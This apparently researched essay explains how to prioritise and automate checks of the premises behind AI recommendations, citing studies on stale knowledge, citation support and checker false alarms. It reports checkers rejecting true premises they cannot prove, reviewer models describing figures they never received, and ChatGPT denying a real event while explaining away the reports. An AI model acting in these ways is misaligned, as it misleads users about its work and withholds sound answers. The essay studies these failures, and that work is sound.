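Nobody can check every premise in a long recommendation, so a reader with ten minutes has to choose. Three questions help:

1. Would the recommendation change if this premise were false?
2. How likely is the premise to be false or outdated?
3. How costly is the check?

The answers combine into a rough priority:

priority = chance that the premise is false × loss avoided by catching the error ÷ checking time.

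Checking a premise has zero priority if the recommendation would be the same whether the premise is true or false, because catching an error would avoid no loss. Suppose a model recommends a trip to a conference in Chile. The figures in this table are invented.

| Premise | Chance it is false | Loss avoided | Time to check | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller needs no visa | 5% | €1,500 | 3 minutes | €25 |
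| The hotel has rooms that week | 20% | €200 | 5 minutes | €8 |
| The fare includes a suitcase | 10% | €60 | 4 minutes | €1.50 |
| The museum near the hotel opened in 1990 | 10% | €0 | 5 minutes | €0 |

The visa comes first, although it is the premise least likely to be false, because an error would waste the whole flight and the rule can be checked on an official website in three minutes. Ranking the premises only by how likely they are to be false would put the hotel first. The estimates can be rough, since the visa would still rank first if its chance of being false were only 2 percent. Premises that come from the same page can share one entry on the list.

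### Whether the recommendation would change

A reader can test a single premise by replacing it. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) automates a broader test for choices between two options. It defines epistemic warrant as the range of situations in which a recommendation has support. For example, if the question is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, engineering students are a narrower case and high-school students are a related one.

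| Warrant | Where the recommendation has support | What the reader still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not even in the situation described | Whether it has any basis |
| Conditional | In the situation described, but not in every narrower case | Which narrower case applies |
| Basic | In every reasonable narrower case, but not in every broader or related one | Whether the decision extends beyond the situation described |
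| Strong | In all of these | Little |

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from a model's behavior. They ask the same question ten more times, then reword it, for example by swapping the options or asking which one is worse. After that they try eight narrower cases and eight broader or related ones. They categorize the recommendation by the first kind of test in which it reverses. Classifying one recommendation takes about 30 extra queries.

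On 100 everyday choices, GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations showed no warrant in 25 cases and Llama 3.1 8B's in 81. For six of the seven models, people agreed with each other significantly more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. A second test is more informative, because people can agree and still be wrong. It used 40 questions that the researchers or outside experts had assigned to categories in advance, and experts reviewed the questions they had not written. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the assigned category for 60 percent of the questions and GPT-4.1 nano's for 30 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

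Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a recommendation would stay the same. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100 percent confidence in their answers on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one. Both reversed their recommendations when asked again and when the question was reworded.

The narrower cases are the most useful for finding necessary premises. If the advice on blood lead reverses when the question specifies a factory in Ireland, the manager knows that the location matters. But the tests cannot show whether a premise is true. A model that has learned only the old legal limit may give the same outdated advice in every version and earn the top category. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn that category for every recommendation. They also note that a limited set of cases can make warrant look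 stronger than it is, because the case that would reverse the advice may be missing.

### Why confidence is a poor guide to staleness

Because old statements usually outnumber new ones in the training text, a model can be very sure of a fact that changed last month.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* measured a model's uncertainty with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. It examined answers that named someone who had left a post before the model's cutoff, where the post had changed hands again since. An entropy threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55 percent of these answers, and the model was more certain of 31 percent of them than of its median correct answer. Asking several times doesn't help much either, since a model tends to retrieve the same outdated name each time.

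The history of a fact is a better guide. If ρ (rho) is the number of times per year that the fact changed in the past, and t is the number of years since the model's cutoff, a simple estimate of the risk is

chance of a change = 1 − e^(−ρt).

For a post that had two changes of holder in ten years, ρ is 0.2 per year, and two years after the cutoff the risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If the premise came from a document, t should run from the day someone last confirmed the document.

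This rule fails for facts that rarely change. The EU's blood lead limit stood at 70 µg/dL from 1998 until 2024. Anyone who applied the rule at the end of 2023 would have counted no changes and estimated a risk of zero, a few months before the EU adopted a new limit. Using the average rate of change for similar regulations would avoid the zero estimate.

### The drift probe

The same researchers looked for a signal of staleness inside the model. They collected the dated histories of 1,342 Wikidata facts about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company. They turned these histories into 3,511 questions about who held each role in a given year between 2010 and 2026.

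The study counts a fact as drifted for a model if the answer at the model's cutoff differs from the answer in the study's April 2026 copy of Wikidata. The same fact can therefore have drifted for one model but not for a newer one. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from then until 2023, and C has coached it since. The question is who coaches it in 2026. The last column shows the number of answers of each kind from all six models in the study.

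| Category | Model's cutoff | Coach the model names | Has the fact drifted? | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | 2024 | C | No | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | 2024 | A or B | No | 1,903 |
| Stale recall | 2022 | A, who had left before the cutoff | Yes | 454 |
| Obsolete-current | 2022 | B, who was coach at the cutoff | Yes | 396 |
| Confabulation | 2022 | D, who is not in the records | Yes | 2,139 |

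Of the wrong answers about drifted facts, 72 percent matched nobody in the records, though gaps in Wikidata or name-matching errors may explain some of these. When the models gave an outdated answer, they named someone who had left before the cutoff slightly more often than the person who held the post at the cutoff.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The drift probe takes the hidden state h at the start of the model's answer and calculates

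score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Each number has its own weight w, and b is a constant. The probe predicts that the fact has drifted when the score is positive. The researchers trained the weights on 80 percent of the facts and tested the probe on the other 20 percent. They did not change the model. They used only questions about years after the model's cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have predicted drift from the year in the question.

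They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen drifted question higher than a randomly chosen one that hasn't drifted. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The probe scored from 0.80 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.93 for Mistral 7B. Eleven methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or error averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

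The comparison gives the probe an advantage, since only the probe had training examples labeled by drift. The probe might also have learned only which facts change often. Comparing it with the rule based on past changes tests this. On facts with at least one earlier change, the rule scored 0.71 and the probe 0.91. On the rest, where the rule can only guess, the probe scored 0.78. The probe therefore uses more than the rate of change.

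In another test, two models with different cutoffs answered identical questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. The probe for the older model gave the higher score at least 97.5 percent of the time. Some of these comparisons used more questions than the held-out facts could supply, so the probes had probably been trained on many of the facts, which would inflate the figure.

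A model's training data cannot cover changes that happened after the data ended, so the probe may be detecting signs that an answer was likely to expire, such as how long someone had already held a post. In line with this, the probe worked best on facts that often appear near dates in a large collection of web text (0.95) and worst on facts that rarely do (0.78).

The researchers then simulated a system that can check only 20 percent of its answers:

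| How the system chose what to check | Stale facts found (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 20 |
| Disagreement in meaning between repeated answers | 24 |
| A probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29 |
| Entropy of the first word fragment | 45 |
| Rule based on past changes | 49 |
| Drift probe | 63 |

The drift probe still missed 37 percent of the stale facts. First-fragment entropy found far more of them than its near-chance AUROC would suggest. Overall accuracy was 76.5 percent with the drift probe, 73.0 percent with entropy and 71.7 percent with random checks. These accuracies would be lower with a real search, because every checked question automatically received the right answer. In a second comparison, limited to answers that named a real office-holder, the drift probe found 66 percent of the outdated answers and the best confidence-based method found 34 percent.

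The probe needs access to a model's hidden states, so an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot cannot run it. Someone without that access can use the rule based on past changes, which needs only a dated history. The probe also covers only what a model recalls, not a stale premise that arrived in a retrieved page or in the user's request. The study tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. It did not test laws, medical guidelines or software versions, but a probe trained on the original four kinds of fact scored 0.79 on 14 new kinds, which is some evidence that it generalizes.

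### Signs of a false premise in a model's output

Premises that were never true need a separate signal. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes whether an answer is right from whether the question should be answered at all. Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

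A harder test used 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of which contained false assumptions. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premises are sound | 0.43–0.67 |
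| The words of the question, without any model | 0.59 |
| The model's hidden states | 0.69–0.78 |

The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Asking them directly whether a question was sound helped a little, but the smaller Qwen model approved nearly every question. Even the models' hidden states gave only a weak signal. A system that used this signal to keep from answering more than 15 percent of the false-premise questions could answer only 9 to 25 percent of the sound ones.

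Wagner also told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without the instruction, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. With it, the model challenged 74 percent of the questions with false premises and 57 percent of the sound ones. When the system gave the instruction only for the 35 percent of questions that looked most suspicious from the hidden states, the model challenged 42 percent of the questions with false premises and 14 percent of the sound ones.

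About a quarter of the questions in the original collection rest on a false premise. At that rate, the instruction alone would produce about 185 justified challenges and 428 false alarms per 1,000 questions. The selective version would produce about 105 of each. A challenge can also introduce a new error. An automatic comparison with reference corrections confirmed the model's correction for only 47 percent of the false-premise questions.

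Stronger models may be much better at this, judging by Claude Opus 5.5's results on faulty database questions. A general request to check the premises mostly makes a small model object more often.

### How often current models guess

An unverified premise is more likely to be false if the model tends to guess when it lacks an answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm calculates

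hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined answers).

Leading models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on the questions they do not get right. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, at 4 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model and answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, is 67, which implies that it answered about 12 percent of all questions wrongly, or about 57 percent of those it did not get right.

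Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent in September, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the firm's November results, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent.

A model with a high rate can still be reliable overall, because the rate covers only the questions the model fails to answer correctly. Fable 5.2 was wrong in only about 13 percent of its answers that were clearly right or wrong. That share is a better starting estimate of the risk that a stated fact is wrong, at least for questions as hard as these.

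Neither figure measures staleness, so a low rate is more reassuring for obscure facts than for facts that change.

### How long to spend on a check

Some checks take one look at an official page, while others involve searching a long draft for an error that may not be there. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long such a search should last. The model builds on search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. It uses these quantities:

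- **q** is the chance that the draft contains an error. The model allows at most one that matters.
- **V** is the number of minutes spent checking.
- **κ** (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- **R** is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once someone finds it.
- **c** is the number of minutes that a missed error costs later, and is larger than R.

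If the checker is equally likely to find the error in each minute of looking, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The expected total time, including the later cost of missed errors, is

V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)c].

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term and saves about q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ minutes in the second. It is worth continuing until the saving falls to one minute:

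q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ = 1.

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

The threshold q† is the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. Below it, even the first minute of checking isn't worth spending, so the best checking time is zero. The ratio q/q† equals q(c − R)/κ, the priority given at the start of this section, which is the chance of an error times the loss avoided, divided by the checking time.

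Suppose κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600. Then q† = 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If 10 percent of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12 minutes. The table shows what happens when the true error rate stays at 10 percent but the checker believes it is higher or lower.

| Believed error rate | Minutes of checking | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts | Expected total minutes per draft |
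|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85 | 51.8 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| 100% | 23.9 | 0.8 | 25.4 |

A checker who believes the rate is 1 percent, a tenth of its true value, spends under a minute per draft and misses ten times as many errors. This saves more than 11 minutes of checking but adds about 33 minutes to the total once the time lost to missed errors is included. Overestimating the rate tenfold adds only about 7 minutes. If missed errors lose this much time, overestimating the rate is therefore safer than underestimating it.

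In this model, a checker who knows the true error rate lets errors through at the rate q† whenever the true rate is above q†. If a better language model makes fewer errors, the checker spends less time and lets the same share through. Fewer errors get through when checking becomes easier. If a dated link beside each figure cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, checking a draft would take about 8 minutes instead of 12, and the checker would miss half as many errors.

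People often don't know c, the time lost to a missed error, but they can calculate the threshold above which checking is worthwhile, R + κ/q. With an error rate of 10 percent, a search is justified if a missed error would lose them more than 60 minutes. With an error rate of 1 percent, the threshold rises to 510 minutes.

The error rate of a new model is also unknown in advance. To be 95 percent confident that it is below q†, a reviewer has to find no errors in about 3/q† consecutive drafts, which is 352 drafts in this example. The drafts must also be for the same kind of task, because a good record on travel plans would be weak evidence of accuracy on legal advice.

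The exact formulas assume that there are no false alarms, that repairs never introduce new errors, and that the checker decides in advance how long to check. If the chance of finding an error changes from minute to minute, the logarithm no longer applies. But under any pattern of detection, trusting the draft too much never leads a checker to check longer or miss fewer errors, as long as they choose the best checking time given their beliefs.

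The assumption of steady progress can fail completely when a premise is stale. Another ten minutes with a guidance page from 2023 will not reveal a limit that the EU adopted in 2024. The formula is useful only if the checker consults a source that could reveal the error.

### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested how too much trust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reviewed short briefs by Claude Haiku 5.5 that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. All the figures came from company filings made after the models' training data was collected. Lijo put one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter, into some of the briefs.

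The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. According to its prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5 percent.

In the main comparison, the reviewer saw the same 40 drafts under two descriptions. Twelve of the drafts contained an error, a true error rate of 30 percent.

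| Error rate given to the reviewer | Average lookups | Drafts with no lookup | Briefs with an error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 9 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 3% (false) | about 2 | 29 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

The false figure saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in missed errors, based on the times the prompt assigned to each. The reviewer missed errors because it did not look for them, not because it had become worse at recognizing them. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief.

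At an error rate of 3 percent, skipping the review is the right choice by the prompt's figures, since missed errors would take up an average of 18 minutes and a full check would take 27. The reviewer reasoned correctly from a false premise about the drafts. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 7 briefs still went out with an error.

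The experiment does not support the exact formula for checking time. When the stated rate was true, the reviewer looked up more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At a rate of 2 percent, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and at rates of 10 percent or higher it always checked every line. Partial checks would have had some value, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

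This small study tested one reviewer model on one kind of task, with the costs stated in its prompt. It provides no direct evidence about people, who rarely know such costs and may keep checking premises out of habit or stop because they are tired.

A developer who sets up such a reviewer should give it an error rate for the drafter only if somebody has counted the drafter's errors. In another part of the study, when the prompt gave no information about the drafter, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts, none of which contained errors. Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate is below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence if the briefs count as independent. At the prices in the prompt, that record would justify skipping the review for briefs of this kind.

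## Checking premises automatically

The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment had both the figures to check and the company's accounts. A program that checks an ordinary recommendation has to identify the premises and find the evidence itself, and it can make mistakes at either step.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Three early systems established the usual procedure. FActScore (2023) split a model's answer into short factual claims and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. Chain-of-Verification (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer them separately and then revise the draft. SAFE (2024) rewrote each claim so that it made sense on its own, then searched Google for evidence.

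Suppose that in October 2026 a model tells the battery plant in Ireland: "Your highest reading is 45, which is under the limit, so nobody needs to change jobs." A checker would take these steps:

1. It splits the answer into single claims: the highest reading is 45 µg/dL, this is under the limit, and workers under the limit can stay in their jobs.
2. It makes each claim understandable alone. "This is under the limit" becomes "In Ireland in October 2026, a blood lead level of 45 µg/dL is under the legal limit for workers."
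3. It searches for dated evidence, and finds a guidance page from 2023 that gives a limit of 70 and a news report from April 2026 that gives a new limit of 30.
4. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim for the right time and place. The newer limit applies in Ireland in October 2026, so the claim is false. If the search had found nothing, the right verdict would have been "unverified".
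5. It revises the recommendation. Replacing 70 with 30 is not enough, because the advice that nobody needs to change jobs depended on the old limit.

The second step adds a country and a date that the answer did not contain. If the checker wrongly places the plant in Ohio, it will check the wrong claim. To save time, the checker can rank the claims and check the necessary premises first.

Splitting an answer into claims can lose a premise before anyone checks it. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that audits legal answers claim by claim. Two people with legal training labeled 148 of its claims without seeing its verdicts. The system flagged 87.5 percent of the claims they found faulty, and 80 percent of its flags were justified. But they saw only claims the system had extracted, so the share of all faulty claims it catches may be lower. Unstated assumptions are especially easy to lose during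 splitting. Claims that something does not exist, such as "no exception applies", are also hard to check because there may be no document to cite.

Revising a report can also make it worse. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. When OpenAI's agent revised its reports, they lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations. After Perplexity's Sonar agent reflected on its own drafts, 68 percent of its reports had no citations at all. A system that corrects one premise should therefore edit only the passages that depend on it and then recheck them.

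### How often citations support their claims

Many cited pages don't support the claim they are cited for, so a citation doesn't always save the checker a search. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC measured this in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They asked 14 models to answer questions using web research, then fetched each cited page. A program tested whether the link worked, and a judge model decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each test for four of the models.

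| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the claim is sound. More searching made the problem worse. As the limit on tool calls (searches and similar steps) rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

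These figures may exaggerate the problem. When several sentences came before a citation, the researchers' program assigned the citation to all of them, though it may have applied to only some. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the figures measure how many premises a reader could confirm from the cited page, not how many are correct.

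Results for the same text can vary widely between checkers. Goo, Kim and colleagues compared five of them in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026). In identical answers, the checkers flagged between about 3 and 18 percent of citations as unsupported. They also differed in which citations they flagged. If two checkers had each flagged 100, only about 27 to 30 would have been flagged by both.

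The differences come largely from how strict each checker is. On 208 human-labeled pairs of claims and passages, the most lenient checker accepted 90 percent of the supported claims but caught only 54 percent of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97 percent of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25 percent of the supported ones. A support rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker produced it.

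Goo and colleagues also show how to set a threshold for an imperfect checker. Collect n citations that people have found to be unsupported, and sort the checker's support scores for them from lowest to highest. To catch at least a share 1 − α of new unsupported citations, flag every citation that scores no higher than number k on this list, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 known failures and a target of 90 percent, k is 90. A new unsupported citation has at least a 90 percent chance of scoring at or below the threshold if it resembles those in the sample. The method doesn't limit false alarms. A guarantee based on a sample of invented claims also wouldn't cover stale premises, which often have a supporting source.

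Some parts of the check are easy to automate:

- **Dead links:** Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 5 to 18 percent of the links cited by ten older models did not work. Between 3 and 13 percent had no copy in a large web archive, so the models probably invented most of these. When three newer models could use a link-checking tool, fewer than 1 percent of their final links were confirmed dead, though the tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent.
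- **Quotations:** In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of clinical claims, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 backed 98 percent of their claims with a quotation that matched the source word for word. The older GPT-4.1 mini did so for 34 percent. A matching quotation may still not support the claim, and one from a withdrawn guideline matches just as well as one from the current version.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces citation errors to their origin by comparing what each part of a research system wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one model searches, another writes notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. The orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its input did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations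 and similar mistakes.

The search model made mistakes in 4 percent of the extracts it copied from pages, but in 62 percent of the sentences in which it summarized several pages. Hirsch and colleagues then gave the orchestrator original extracts instead of rewritten notes and told it not to use information without a citation. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 percentage points. Original extracts may also help keep dates attached to premises.

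### Whether the cited document is still in force

A cited document can support a claim word for word even after a newer document has replaced it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judge models notice this, using 48 technical standards for the internet that newer ones had replaced. Each question asked which document applied on a certain date, and the answer cited the old one. The judge saw the title, date and summary of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence stating that one replaced the other.

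In some versions, the judge also saw a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. When the record was correct, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Same record, labeled as an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
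|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Even with the true statement "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught only 6 and GPT-5.5 only 10. The judges seem to have assumed the record settled the question, much as the models in Liu and Gao's study accepted false assurances about code.

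With the warning, three of the judges recovered most of the correct detections they had lost, but their false alarms also returned. The test included 48 older standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. Without a record, the judges wrongly called 6 to 9 of these replaced. An accurate line from the record reduced these errors to between 0 and 4, but with the warning, the three larger judges again made 6 to 8. Without a record, the judges made this error only when the two titles were nearly identical, so they may have taken the similarity as a sign of replacement. Some of these objections were defensible because the newer document introduced a new version of the protocol.

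A system could use a simple program to look up known replacements and a model to compare the documents without seeing the record. By the study's counts, this would catch 47 of the 48 errors with Gemini, 24 through the lookup and 23 through the comparison. The model would still raise false alarms about amended documents, and it could make the comparison only if the search had found the newer document. Labeling sources with validity periods would make the task easier, as long as a missing end date means "unknown" and not "still in force".

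### False alarms about true premises

A checker that rejects too many true premises can leave users worse off than no checker. The fullest evidence comes from the study by Wang and colleagues that found false presuppositions in about 13 of 100 real questions to chatbots. The study tested several ways of detecting false presuppositions on four sets of questions: search queries, questions from a Reddit forum, questions about cancer, and artificial questions such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

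One common method is to extract the presuppositions from a question, check each one, and tell the model to correct any that fail. Another is to ask the model, before it answers, whether the question contains a false assumption. The researchers also used a program that repeatedly rewrites the instructions to improve the model's score. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, without search. The first column of figures gives the percentage of false presuppositions the model fully corrected, and the second gives the percentage of sound questions it answered without raising any doubt.

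| Method | False presuppositions corrected | Sound questions answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29 | 100 |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds of question | 50 | 96 |
| Extract presuppositions and check each | 57 | 63 |
| Ask first whether the question contains a false assumption | 92 | 5 |
| Instructions tuned only on questions with false presuppositions | 97 | 21 |

Across nearly all the models and question sets, the methods that corrected the most false presuppositions also raised the most objections to sound questions. When the researchers weighted the scores to reflect false presuppositions in 13 percent of questions, answering directly scored best. On the cancer questions, instructions tuned on both kinds of question did about as well, based on the published scores. This weighting treats a missed false presupposition and a needless objection as equally bad, but a patient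 might reasonably accept several needless objections to avoid one dangerous mistake.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the checker the correct list of presuppositions, so it only had to judge whether each was true. On the artificial questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7 percent of the false presuppositions and accepted 76.3 percent of the true ones. On the cancer questions, it rejected 96 percent of the false ones but accepted only 31 percent of the true ones.

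These figures show how far a user could trust a flag. Let r be the share of questions with a false presupposition, c the share of false presuppositions that the checker catches, and f the share of true ones that it wrongly rejects. Then

share of flags that are right = r × c ÷ [r × c + (1 − r) × f].

The table applies this to 1,000 questions, with r at 13 percent and exactly one presupposition in each question.

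| | Artificial questions | Cancer questions |
|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions caught | 122 | 125 |
| False presuppositions missed | 8 | 5 |
| True presuppositions wrongly flagged | 206 | 600 |
| Share of flags that are right | 37% | 17% |

The checker misses very few false presuppositions, but most of its flags are wrong because true presuppositions are much more common than false ones. For half of its flags to be right at the first checker's catch rate, it would have to accept 86 percent of true presuppositions instead of 76 percent.

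Assuming one presupposition per question makes the checker look better than it would be in practice. Suppose each question has three presuppositions, at most one of them false, and the checker's errors are independent. It would then accept all three in a sound question only 44 percent of the time (0.763³), so it would flag more than half of the sound questions. Only about 21 percent of flagged questions would contain a false presupposition.

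The 13 percent figure is also uncertain. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 percent. At those rates, between about a quarter and half of the flags on the artificial questions would be right. The researchers warn that false presuppositions may be more common in fields such as medicine, where people know less. But even on the cancer questions, at least 42 percent of questions would have to contain a false presupposition for half of the flags to be right.

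More reasoning didn't help. With web search and reasoning turned on, Gemini accepted 21 percent of the true presuppositions about cancer, down from 31 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject what they cannot prove. The instructions may have contributed, because they allowed only the answers "true" and "false". A checker that could also answer "not enough evidence" might raise fewer false alarms, although the study did not test this.

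In the extract-and-check method, the model corrects a presupposition as soon as it fails the check, so if the check wrongly rejects a true presupposition, the model can tell the user it is false. It would be safer to search again after a failed check, or to note that the premise is unconfirmed.

### Checkers with outdated knowledge

A checker that relies on its own memory can raise false alarms about anything that happened after its training. If it learned that the blood lead limit in Ireland is 70, it will approve the old figure and reject the new limit of 30, which would reverse the correction that the plant needs.

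Something similar happened after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When Wired asked ChatGPT about the event hours later, it replied "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Wired called such answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff. ChatGPT was acting as a general assistant, but a fact-checker that relied on the same model's memory could make the same mistake.

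Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that the answer also explained why people might believe the news, blaming sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The explanation makes the error harder to catch, because a user could take it as a sign that the model had looked into the reports. Perplexity also got the event wrong, while Claude and Google's assistant did not, so the mistake was avoidable.

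*RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark, found that models were significantly less accurate at judging claims that dated from after their knowledge cutoffs. In one example, a model correctly rejected a false claim after finding authoritative evidence through web search.

A checker should search whenever a claim could have changed since its training cutoff, and it should never treat a claim's absence from its memory as evidence that the claim is false. If the search finds nothing, the checker should report the claim as unverified.

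### Planted errors in research papers

Some errors can be found without outside evidence because the document contradicts itself. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 such errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. For example, an abstract claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave 2.25. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers.

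The models found 12.1 percent of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. A one-sentence instruction to verify the paper, for example by comparing the numbers in the abstract with the results, raised this to 22.2 percent. The instruction is worth including because it adds little to the prompt, but the models still missed 78 percent of the errors. Alharbi did not report how many unfounded objections the instruction produced.

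Detection rates depended heavily on the kind of error. In text-only reviews with the ordinary request, Pixtral found 67 percent of the invalid statistical claims and 36 percent of the contradictory numbers. Qwen found 28 percent and 1 percent. Neither model found any case where the stated direction of an effect had been reversed. A reviewer can see from a single sentence that a result with a p-value of 0.08 is wrongly described as significant, but has to compare separate passages to find the other errors. The judge models that missed deleted steps in arithmetic solutions had a similar weakness.

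The reviews also seemed more careful than they were. Half of those written from text alone described figures that the models had never received. Average scores in these text-only reviews stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, whether human reviewers had rated the papers highly or poorly.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may find many more errors. But every planted error conflicted with evidence elsewhere in the paper, while a recommendation based on a single outdated page may contain no such evidence.

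### Writing down suspicions before testing them

How a checker frames its question affects what it finds. Suppose someone asks an assistant to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The assistant correctly confirms the total and the guest list, but one guest cancelled by message, so the list includes someone who wasn't there. An assistant that looks only for evidence in favor of its plan could easily miss the message.

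Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, built a method called BlackSwan that looks for evidence against the plan instead. It applies whenever an agent, meaning a model that can act through other software, is about to change something:

1. The agent proposes an action and states what the action should achieve.
2. Before looking anything up, it writes a list of specific ways the action could be wrong. Each suspicion must concern a particular part of the action, and some observation must be able to test it. For the dinner bill, one suspicion could be that somebody on the guest list did not attend.
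3. It tests every suspicion by reading messages or records, without changing anything. It then marks each one as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved.
4. If it has confirmed any suspicion, it drops the action and drafts another. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Writing the list of suspicions first matters because an agent that generates them while searching tends to raise ones that look easy to dismiss. Scientists register their hypotheses before collecting data for a similar reason. The written list also prevents the agent from silently dropping a suspicion that proves awkward.

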